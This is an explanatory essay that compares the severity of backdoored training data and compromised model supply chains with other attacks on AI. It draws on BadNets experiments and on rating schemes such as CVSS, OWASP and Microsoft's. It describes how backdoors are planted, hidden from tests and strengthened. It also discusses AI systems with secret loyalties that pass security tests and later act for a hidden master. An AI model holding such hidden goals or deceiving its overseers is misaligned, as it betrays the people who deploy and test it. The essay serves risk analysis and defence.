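# Backdoored Training Data and Compromised Model Supply Chains: How Severe They Are Among Attacks on AI

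## What a model backdoor is and what a severity rating measures

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose in advance. This condition, called the trigger, can be anything the model can detect in its input, such as a word, a pattern in an image or a date. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the model directly or through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

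Poisoning is older than backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group trained a spam filter on "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, which made it block legitimate mail too. An owner who monitors a system's accuracy will usually notice such attacks because they make the whole system worse, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged.

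Security practitioners disagree about how severe such an attack is compared with others, partly over the facts and partly over the meaning of "severe".

### How a model is made, and where an attacker can enter

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by a training program. The program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the answer paired with it using a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The goal is to find the weights Θ that minimise the sum of L(F_Θ(x), z) over all the examples, where F_Θ is the model, x an input, z its paired answer and L the loss. Honest and dishonest examples enter this sum in the same way, so anyone who contributes pairs of x and z has some influence over the weights.

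Large language models first learn general patterns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers collect text on that scale from the web, and nobody can read it all. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change what they serve.

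Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, which is chosen more carefully. People write examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. Developers may recruit many contributors for this work, any of whom could be hostile.

The developer then either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or releases them as files. Other organisations download the files, fine-tune the model again for their own purposes and build products on it. At this point an attacker can offer a model of their own or tamper with somebody else's. The model supply chain consists of the datasets, base models, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), software packages, hosting sites and hardware that go into a deployed model. Different organisations tend to control different parts of that chain,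 more so in generative AI than in older predictive systems.

In deployment, the model works on real inputs, often together with the operator's instructions, documents that other software fetches, and tools such as a web browser. Most attacks at this stage go through the inputs. One exception exploits quantisation, the conversion of weights to less precise numbers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which a language model looked harmless at full precision and became harmful after quantisation. If a company tests only the file it downloaded and then deploys a quantised version, its tests can miss the harmful behaviour.

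### Poisoned data, altered weights and malicious code

People use the term "compromised model" for poisoned training data, directly altered weights, and malicious code in a model file or package. It helps to distinguish between them.

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the model, but can't control how someone else trains it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can choose the examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic, though it typically requires more poisoned samples.

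Altering the weights requires access to the model itself. The attacker may be the contractor who trains the model, the host of its files, or a participant in federated learning, where many parties train one model together by sending weight changes to a central server. More access gives the attacker more control, since someone who holds the whole model can plant a backdoor, test it and adjust it before handing the model over.

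Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. Some model formats allow files to contain program code that runs when someone loads the file. This code can steal passwords or give an outsider control of the computer, even if the model's weights are sound and the model is never run.

Poisoned data and altered weights can both leave a trained-in backdoor in a model's weights. Such a backdoor can only change the model's outputs, so its harm depends on what people or programs do with them. Malware in a model file can do whatever the account that loaded the file has permission to do. Vassilev and colleagues expect conventional scanning of model files to help with some supply-chain risks, but think poisoned weights require new methods.

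Their own categories make this distinction differently, grouping malicious code that a supplier adds to a model with tampered weights, under supply-chain model poisoning. This grouping makes sense because code can also do damage during training. In the Dropout Attack, which they describe, an attacker manipulates the random numbers that a training program uses, which lowers the model's accuracy on chosen classes and leaves it with bad weights. A workable test is to imagine copying only the weights into a clean file. The harmful behaviour is a trained-in backdoor if it would persist in the copy, and was probably malware if it would not. The test does not settle every case, since researchers have also built backdoors into a model's architecture, the layout of its layers.

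### BadNets, the first demonstration

According to the NIST taxonomy, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the first backdoor poisoning attack in *BadNets*. Training an image classifier could then take weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a model that somebody else had trained. Gu and colleagues examined what a dishonest trainer could do.

In their scenario, the user fixes the architecture, sends it to the trainer with the training data, and gets weights back. The user then tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy is at least a target a*. The attacker therefore needs a network F′ that scores at least a* on clean images. For an image x with the trigger, F′ should output l(x), a label that the attacker wants and an honestly trained network would not give. The attack success rate is the share of triggered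 images for which F′ outputs l(x).

An attacker free to redesign the network could simply build two, one to classify images and one to look for the trigger, and add a layer that lets the trigger detector overrule the classifier. With the architecture fixed, both jobs have to fit into one set of weights. Gu and colleagues managed this by poisoning the training set. They took a random portion of the images, added copies with the trigger drawn on, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained as usual. (In some runs they also had to change training settings to get the error down, which a trainer can do and a mere contributor of data cannot.)

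BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images, so no clean image could set it off by accident. The experiment covered all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network trained on clean data, and in some cases it fell. At most 0.09% of the triggered digits failed to get the attacker's label. In another version, which made the network read every digit as the next one up, more than 99% of triggered images got the attacker's label. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

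Misreading a digit because of a bright pixel endangers nobody, so BadNets also tested the attack on road signs. It used 8,612 American traffic images with stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and trained networks to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
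|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | – |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The averages hide a drop in accuracy on one type of sign. The network with the bomb trigger was 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the honest network, so a user who set an accuracy target for each type of sign might have rejected it. The backdoor triggered by a yellow square was harder to detect. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph of one sign, but the result showed that the trigger need not be a digital edit.

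BadNets also describes a network trained to give any wrong answer when a traffic sign had a yellow square sticker on it. The network classified only 1.3% of these signs correctly. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of them correctly, so the sticker itself explains little of the failure.

Gu and colleagues used this last network to test whether a backdoor survives retraining. A user who downloaded it to recognise Swedish signs would usually apply transfer learning, keeping the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retraining only the final ones. Gu and colleagues did this with clean Swedish images. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one retrained from an American network without a backdoor, so the user would have had no reason for suspicion. On signs with the yellow square it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for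 the network without the backdoor. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker. It had made the American network wrong on nearly every sign with the square, but it added fewer than nine percentage points to the Swedish network's error rate on such signs.

To strengthen the backdoor, the researchers found three groups of neurons in the American network that became active only in the presence of the trigger. Before the retraining, they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k. With k at 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. This version is the source of the 25% drop in the paper's abstract. With k at 100, the figures were 30.8% and 59.4%, and the network was so much worse than one without a backdoor that a careful user would probably have rejected it. The strengthening also requires changing weights directly, which an attacker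 who could only add images to a dataset could not do.

Gu and colleagues also looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular place to download trained models, which had 39. They found 22 model pages with no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file has not changed. One widely used model had a checksum that did not match its file, probably because of an innocent mistake, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

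These experiments are now dated because the networks were small, the attacker ran the entire training, and an attacker could not poison 10% of a large language model's training text. Later researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition and hidden sounds as triggers for speech systems. In language models, the trigger can be a phrase that switches off the model's refusals, and poisoned code assistants can be made to suggest insecure code. The measurements that Gu and colleagues chose, accuracy on clean inputs and attack success on triggered ones, remain the natural way to describe a backdoor.

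### Attacks on a model in use, and theft

An inference-time attack works through the inputs to a model in use and leaves the model unchanged. The classic case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make the model make a mistake. A sticker on a stop sign can be an adversarial example or the trigger for a backdoor. It is an adversarial example if the attacker computes a sticker that fools a network that hasn't been tampered with, and the attacker then has to use whatever pattern happens to work. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern beforehand and trains the network to respond to it.

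Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models, in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction. These systems are vulnerable because they are built to take the operator's instructions and outside data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes what a visitor typed into a form. They distinguish direct attacks, where the user writes the hostile text, from indirect ones, where a third party leaves it in a web page, email or document that the system later retrieves. In an indirect attack, the user is often the victim. Poisoning a retrieval system's document store also belongs here, despite its name, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

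Some attackers want to steal information about a model or its training data rather than change either one. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the outputs to reconstruct information about the weights or architecture, or to build a copy that performs about as well. Other attacks recover training data or determine whether a particular person's record was in it. The victim's model keeps working properly, although a stolen copy can help an attacker prepare better adversarial inputs.

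| Attack | What the attacker controls | Change to the model | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | Yes, through training | Poisoning |
| Altered weights | The model's parameters | Yes, directly | Model poisoning |
| Malicious code in a file or package | Software that the victim loads | Not necessarily | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Adversarial example | An input | No | Evasion |
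| Prompt injection | A prompt or a retrieved document | No | Direct or indirect prompt injection |
| Model extraction | Queries | No | Privacy compromise |

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy exposes restricted information. For generative models they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs. One type of attack in the table can fall under several of these categories. Indirect prompt injection can target availability, integrity or privacy, and for generative systems backdoor poisoning appears under both integrity and privacy.

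In their discussion of predictive models, they write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model sees in use. This affects how dangerous a backdoor is, because somebody still has to present the trigger after the backdoor is planted. For a road sign, that means a person has to put a sticker on the sign. The requirement is weaker if the trigger is a date or a common phrase, because the date will arrive anyway and an innocent user will type the phrase.

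The taxonomy does not rank attacks or specify how organisations should weigh them. It also makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, which it describes as highly dependent on the application.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences are if an attack succeeds. Likelihood is the probability that someone attempts the attack and succeeds. Risk combines the two. Vassilev and colleagues define it similarly, as a measure of how far an event threatens an organisation and how severe the outcome would be.

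The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them. Suppose one attack would cost a company $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, while another would cost $500,000 and has a 1 in 2 chance. The first is a hundred times as severe, but its expected cost is $50,000 a year, compared with $250,000 for the second. A company that could not survive a $50 million loss might still guard against the first attack before the second, so multiplying does not settle every choice. But the example shows how two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which attack is "worse".

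The likelihood of a backdoor attack depends partly on how much poisoned data the attacker needs. Its severity depends partly on its reach, which is the number of users and systems that one compromise affects, and on how hard it is to repair. Detection affects both likelihood and severity, because few attacks will succeed if buyers can find backdoors before they deploy a model, and those that succeed will do harm for longer if nobody can find them.

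The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard scale for rating software flaws. It belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer incident response teams. Each flaw gets a number from 0 to 10, which NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, translates into bands from None to Critical. The core of the system is the base score, which combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in others beyond it. Ease of exploitation includes what privileges an attacker needs and whether a user has to do something, as listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk" and warns against using it alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation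 Guide* describes the score as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and strongly recommends that organisations adjust it with Threat and Environmental metrics. The Environmental metrics cover such things as the security controls already in place and the importance of the affected system, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification.

Severity in CVSS therefore differs somewhat from severity in the ordinary sense, because the base score includes ease of exploitation, which has more to do with likelihood. The worst-case assumption matters even more for AI models, because the same backdoored sign reader could be used in a car's braking system or in a student's coursework. Its base score would be the same in both cases, though the environmental metrics could account for the difference.

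## The case that model compromise is the most severe attack on AI

The argument for ranking model compromise above every other attack on AI starts after the attack has succeeded. A successful prompt injection affects the systems that read the hostile text, and it usually stops when somebody removes the text. A backdoor goes wherever the model goes. The argument has six premises:

1. Persistence: the compromise is in the model itself, so it is there in every session without further work by the attacker.
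2. Reach: it affects everyone who uses the model or builds on it.
3. Concealment: normal tests do not reveal it.
4. Repair: nobody can patch it the way they would patch a software bug.
5. Timing: the attacker chooses when it acts.
6. Comparison: no other attack on AI combines these properties.

The conclusion is that a successful model compromise does more harm than any other successful attack. Without the sixth premise, the other five show only that model compromise is very bad. The conclusion is about severity alone, so it could be true even if a model compromise succeeded only once in a century.

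Several recent publications defend parts of this argument. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, explains why models are hard to repair. A programmer who finds a bug can rewrite the faulty lines, but a model has no such lines because its "knowledge is distributed across these countless weighted connections". In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Hershkovitz (2026) examines two partial repairs: removing the neurons that seem to hold the backdoor, and trying to make the model unlearn the poisoned examples. He concludes that full retraining on verified clean data "remains the most reliable remedy".

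*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, explains the reach of a compromised model using the engineering idea of common-mode failure, in which a single fault brings down systems that were supposed to be independent. Two power companies may have separate networks and staff and still run the same compromised model. Hershkovitz calls this a "one-to-many compromise". He also describes poisoning as "a strategically distinct class of adversarial threat", which does not necessarily make it the most severe.

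### What each premise contributes

The total harm from a compromise is roughly N × T × r × h, where N is the number of systems that run the model, T is the number of days until their owners remove the compromise, r is how often per day it acts in each system, and h is the harm it does each time. Reach increases N. Persistence lets T extend beyond one session, and concealment and difficult repair make it longer still. Control over timing lets the attacker act when h is highest.

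Suppose a prompt injection costs one company $10,000. A backdoor that costs each affected company only $100 a day would do $9 million of harm if it ran in 1,000 companies for 90 days, which is 900 times as much. But if only five companies had installed the model and they removed the backdoor after a day, the harm would be $500. The conclusion holds only if the number of companies (N) and the duration (T) are both large, and the daily harm to each company (h) is more than trivial. None of the premises guarantees the condition on h. A backdoor in a model that nobody uses for anything important could satisfy the first five premises and do very little damage.

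Staying hidden also limits the harm a backdoor can do, because the more often it acts, the more chances its victims have to notice. An attacker can get around this by keeping each act small enough to pass for ordinary error. In Hershkovitz's example, military forecasting models misallocate supplies or distort maintenance schedules, and the failures look like "natural drift". Or the attacker can wait and then act everywhere at once.

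These two strategies both need persistence and reach, but they differ in how much they depend on the other three premises. Slow distortion needs the backdoor to stay hidden while it is active, and it does more harm if repair is difficult, but its timing hardly matters. A single coordinated strike depends on timing and on the backdoor staying hidden beforehand. Difficulty of repair matters less for a strike because much of the harm happens before repair can begin. Counting all five premises at full strength for the same attack would therefore be an exaggeration.

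The number of companies a backdoor puts at risk also depends on its trigger. If the attacker has to enter a secret phrase to activate the backdoor, only companies whose systems will accept that input are at risk, however many run the model. Companies that build on a model also often retrain it first, and retraining made the backdoor much weaker in the road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues.

### What practitioners have said they fear

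This view has some history among practitioners. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and asked each which attack would affect it most. Poisoning got the most votes, with ten. Model stealing got six, backdoored models and model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model) got four each, and adversarial examples got two. The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The question was close to one about severity because it asked about an attack's effect, not its likelihood.

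Still, these answers only weakly support the argument. Nobody chose attacks on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies, although both were on the list. The list did not include prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and began posting abuse within a day. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about inappropriate recommendations. But Tay's failure was visible to everyone, so it lacked the concealment that makes a backdoor dangerous.

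Most of the 28 organisations were American or European, and ten were cybersecurity companies, so the sample leaned towards organisations that think about security. Even so, only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

A later survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found real cases of both poisoning and evasion, but ordinary security problems, such as botnets and the theft of computing resources, seemed to be a larger concern. Respondents who reported more prior knowledge of attacks on machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks.

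Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. In their survey, people with education or work experience in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. They had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, and the result concerns such attacks in general. Security training may help people see a real danger, or it may just make them worry more about attacks, and we can't determine which from a survey of opinions.

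### How 56 attacks on language models scored

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) make a more systematic comparison in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven classes, under four existing schemes. Two of the schemes were CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, a method from the Open Web Application Security Project in which an assessor scores likelihood and impact out of ten and multiplies the two. Impact includes technical damage and harm to finances, reputation, legal compliance and privacy.

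Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI), rather than experts, for the initial scoring. They averaged the systems' scores for each factor, read their reasoning, and questioned any system that seemed to have misinterpreted a factor. To test the method, they compared its results with official ratings for nine known software flaws, and the CVSS factors matched in seven cases. But these were ordinary flaws from 2014 to 2019, and their official ratings may have been in the systems' training data, so the test provides little evidence of whether the systems can judge attacks on models.

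The table gives averages for each class, calculated from the published scores for individual attacks. The overall OWASP scores are on a ten-point scale.

| Class of attack | CVSS | OWASP overall | OWASP likelihood | OWASP impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Inferring whether data was in the training set | 8.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Extracting training data or prompts | 7.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
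| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks without access to the model's internals | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Jailbreaks with such access | 7.7 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Evasion | 6.9 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions.)

Poisoning and backdoors rank fourth out of seven on CVSS and first on the OWASP rating, which combines impact and likelihood. Poisoning has the highest impact by a clear margin but only the third-highest likelihood, as one would expect if model compromise were the most severe attack but not the most probable.

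Poisoning's lead in impact has little to do with persistence or reach, however, because none of the OWASP impact factors measures how many users an attack affects, how long it lasts or how hard it is to repair. Poisoning scores high because the AI systems rated it as damaging to both confidentiality and integrity, and to a lesser extent availability, whereas they rated most other attacks as damaging mainly to one of these. On business harm alone, both kinds of attack on training data score higher than poisoning. DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that Mansour Bahar and Wazan also used, has a factor for affected users. Poisoning averages 7.6 out of 10 on it and the other classes between 6.9 and 7.5, so the ratings show almost no difference in reach.

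The scores themselves also have problems. The OWASP calculation gives an attack that requires more expertise a higher skill mark, which raises its likelihood when it should lower it. Poisoning has the highest skill marks of any class, so this raises its score the most. One attack on personal data appears in two classes and scores 3.7 in one and 4.0 in the other. The 0.3 gap is more than half of poisoning's lead over the next class. Two of the eight "poisoning" attacks, one through prompts and one through retrieved documents, leave the model's weights unchanged, although excluding them would barely change the averages.

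Mansour Bahar and Wazan do not trust the scores as a ranking either. They found that many of the factors varied too little to be informative. For instance, 55 of the 56 attacks received the same CVSS value for where an attacker can strike from. They think the schemes focus too much on technical damage, leave out how people use the model, and rely too much on the assessor's judgement. GPT-4o gave the first two attacks identical OWASP scores until they asked it for distinct ones.

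The attacks could be about equally severe, so low variation doesn't prove that a scheme is invalid. But here the assessors were unreliable and the scheme left out most of the relevant properties. The OWASP result is therefore only slight evidence that model compromise is the most severe attack, and the CVSS result is equally slight evidence that it isn't.

### Secret loyalties and national security

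The argument is strongest when the victim is a state and the attacker wants power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users but actually serve one person or a small group. They argue that the head of an AI project could build such systems, and give the example of military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has warned of a similar danger, which it calls AI sleeper agents.

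A secret loyalty is a backdoor with an unusually broad trigger. BadNets used a fixed pattern of pixels, but a secret loyalty would be triggered by any situation in which the model could help whoever it secretly serves. The model would have to recognise the situation and decide what to do, which takes far more capability than an image classifier has. A secret loyalty would also be harder to test for, because a tester would have to guess which situation would trigger it and simulate that situation convincingly.

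Hershkovitz makes a version of this argument that doesn't require a model to have loyalties. He points out that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune publicly available models, so an adversary who corrupts one of these models, or a dataset used to train it, can influence a classified system without breaking into a classified network. The same model might also help screen visa applications or detect fraud, so one compromise could affect several departments at once.

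Hershkovitz worries most about backdoors that stay dormant. The trigger could be a pattern painted on enemy vehicles, or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in war. Peacetime tests would never include it, so the backdoor would first act in a crisis, when commanders were relying on the system most. Even then, they might mistake the failure for an ordinary error. Hershkovitz argues that this creates a "deterrence deficit". A government deters an attack by showing that it knows about the threat and will punish the attacker, and it can't do that with a backdoor it hasn't found.

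He adds that suspicion alone does damage. If commanders think someone may have poisoned a system, they will decide more slowly or stop using it, and either response helps an adversary. The formula above leaves out this harm, which can occur even if the backdoor never acts or doesn't exist. The harm also isn't specific to backdoors, since a few well-publicised prompt injections could destroy trust in a system just as effectively.

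The national-security version rests mostly on reasoning about what could happen. Hershkovitz gives four main examples: Tay, the manipulation of Wikipedia and of a large public image dataset, a Russian-linked network that spreads propaganda where AI developers may collect it, and a study that poisoned a model that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin. These show that bad data can get into AI systems and that the resulting errors could be dangerous. None involves a hidden trigger that lay dormant in a government system and then activated.

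### Whether the argument assumes too powerful an attacker

One objection to ranking model compromise first among threats is that only an insider or a state could carry it out. To give a leading model a secret loyalty, an attacker would need access to its training or weights and would have to get the result past colleagues who were testing it.

This objection counts against ranking model compromise first by risk, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about severity, which assumes the attack succeeds. Insiders and states do exist, though, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that poor access controls on stored models could let a malicious insider change the weights and compromise "numerous downstream applications without detection". In the scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the insider runs the project, so controls overseen by the project's leadership would offer little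 protection.

Hershkovitz also rejects the objection's premise. He writes that "the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations", and his list of possible attackers includes criminals, business competitors and people with few resources. It may be enough for them to leave corrupted material where a developer will later collect it, without breaking into anything.

This reply works better for some attacks than for others. Someone who plants text on a public website doesn't control the training, but may still be able to create a crude association between a phrase and an output. Giving a model a loyalty that survives further training, and that the model acts on when it recognises an opportunity, is much harder and probably requires an insider. An attack that combines the severity of the second with the ease of the first may not exist.

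A fair comparison also has to assume the same attacker for every attack. An insider who can alter a model's weights could probably copy them or shut the service down instead. If governments and companies rely on the model, a backdoor could plausibly do more damage than either, because a shutdown is obvious at once and a stolen copy leaves the original working properly. This is harder to argue for an outsider who can only publish text, because they could also use the text for prompt injection, which would work as soon as an AI system read it, without anyone having to train a model on it.

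## The case for rating by use, and for ranking other attacks higher

The same backdoor can be dangerous in one system and harmless in another. Some security teams therefore hold that no class of attack has a fixed severity, and that a rating should depend on what the attacked system does and whom it serves. Other practitioners do rank classes of attack, but they put prompt injection above model compromise.

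### How Microsoft rates poisoning, prompt injection and theft

When someone reports a security flaw in a Microsoft product, the company's security response centre uses published tables to help decide how serious it is. The table for AI systems, as it stood in November 2024, gives most attacks several possible ratings. Microsoft rates three of them as follows:

| Attack | Circumstances | Rating |
|---|---|---|
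| Data or model poisoning | The model makes decisions that affect other users, or they see what it generates | Critical |
| Data or model poisoning | The model's decisions and content affect only the attacker | Low |
| Prompt injection | Steals another user's data or acts with their privileges, without any action by the user | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Does the same, but the user has to click something | Important |
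| Prompt injection | Only changes the output | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Model stealing | The architecture or weights are confidential | Critical |
| Model stealing | They are classed as general information | Important |
| Model stealing | They are public | Low |

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that announced the scheme, explains that the severity of poisoning "depends on how the impacted model is used". Anyone who reports poisoning must demonstrate an effect on the final model that would not exist without it. For a backdoor, that means showing that it survives into the final model and that particular inputs trigger it. An attack would rate Low if, for example, a customer corrupted a private model copy that nobody else used, although the announcement had put such cases out of scope.

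The class of an attack therefore predicts little on its own, since poisoning and theft can both rate anywhere from Low to Critical. But comparing different attacks on the same product gives some support to people who rank model compromise first. Suppose an assistant writes text for many customers but can't reach their data or act for them. Poisoning it is Critical, because other users see what it writes, while changing its text through prompt injection gets no security rating. If the assistant can also read customers' email, an injection that steals that email is Critical too, but only if it works without a click. Poisoning therefore never rates below prompt injection for a product that serves other people. A plausible reason is that poisoning changes the model behind every response, whereas an injection manipulates individual responses.

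Stealing a model can be more severe than poisoning it. If a customer is the only user of their copy of a confidential model, poisoning that copy rates Low, but extracting its weights rates Critical.

However, Microsoft's ratings don't depend on the number of users, so a poisoned model that serves one other person gets the same rating as one that serves a hundred million. The ratings also don't reflect how long a backdoor stays hidden or what it takes to repair, so they can't be used to confirm the argument from reach and persistence. Microsoft puts direct changes to stored weights under an older category, Tampering, so it would assess the same backdoor in the same model under different definitions depending on whether the attacker introduced it through the training data or the weights.

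### A scoring equation for AI agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to capture the effect of use in a number. OWASP designed it for agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by planning and by acting through other software. Version 0.8 starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, adds an uplift for what the agent can do, and reduces the total if the owner has good defences:

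uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the base score and the maximum, so the uplift can never push the total above 10. F is the sum of ten marks for features of the agent that could make an attack worse. Each mark is 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- the breadth and power of its tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
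- using broad information about its surroundings to make decisions
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that outsiders can't trace
- memory that persists between sessions
- changing identity or permissions as it runs
- working with other agents
- modifying itself

T depends on how far attackers have developed the attack. It is 1 if they are already using it, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed description exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working attack. M is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the owner has tested. The default is 1, and OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional.

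OWASP's example of supply-chain risk is a state-backed attacker who uses a fake account to add malicious code to an open-source library. When the victim's agent starts, it loads the library, and the code takes over the computer. The attack arrives over the internet, needs no privileges on the victim's system and no action by a user, and gives the attacker complete control, so its CVSS base score is 9.3. The ten marks add up to 6.5:

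uplift = (10 − 9.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.44

AIVSS = (9.3 + 0.44) × 1 = 9.7

In another example, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift an online assistant's goal little by little, until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the software that monitors it. This takes skill and a long conversation, and the damage is limited, so the base score is only 2.1. The marks again add up to 6.5:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

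AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

The uplift fills 63% of the gap in both cases, but the gap is eleven times as wide for the prompt injection. OWASP treats a large uplift on a small base as a sign that the agent's freedom to act is the main problem, and it advises the owner to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw.

In a third example, an attacker also injects instructions through the user interface, but the target is an agent that can generate and run code inside a company, and it infects internal systems. That attack has a base score of 9.4, marks of 9.0 and a final score of 9.9. Prompt injection therefore scores below the malicious library against one agent and slightly above it against another, as people who rate by use would expect.

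AIVSS is less useful for deciding whether model compromise is special. The malicious library gets a full mark because it could spread to other agents built on the same framework, and another because it looks just like the real library. These marks correspond to reach and concealment, and each adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.07, to the final score. The library would have scored 9.3 with all ten marks at zero and 10.0 with all ten at 1. An attack that starts near the top of the scale can therefore gain little from these marks, and the number of companies that installed the library doesn't enter the calculation.

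OWASP warns that a step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10, and tells assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. Seven of its ten examples, including the library and the code-running agent, are Critical, so the bands don't separate them. The equation's method of filling 63% of a gap also makes sense only if each point represents a comparable increase in harm, which OWASP says isn't the case.

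OWASP ranks its ten agent risks by how severe experts judged them to be. Tool misuse is first and supply-chain risk is eighth, although the equation gives the supply-chain example the joint third-highest score. Manipulation of goals and instructions is last, even though it is close to prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. Prompt injection can also cause tool misuse, so its rank depends on how OWASP divides the risks.

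The library in the example is malware, so its score would not apply to a trained-in backdoor. Removing an agent's tools limits a trained-in backdoor but does little to stop malicious code that already controls the computer. The closest other example is an insider who corrupts the documents that a public-relations agent retrieves, so that the agent leaks company data. That attack's score rises from 5.8 to 8.9, but the attack doesn't alter the model's weights.

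Defences can change the rating more than the agent's features do. If the agent that loads the malicious library had strong defences, the score would be 9.74 × 0.67 = 6.5, which is Medium. This is well below the base score, which OWASP describes as a floor.

OWASP's incident response guide uses a simpler rule, rating an incident by its highest score on any dimension. An incident that scored 9 on one dimension and 2 on three others would average 3.75 but rate as a 9, so low scores can't offset a disastrous one. But an attack that is terrible in one respect rates as high as one that is terrible in every respect, so an assessor can't use the rule to show that a combination of bad properties makes model compromise worse than anything else.

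### Who is doing the rating

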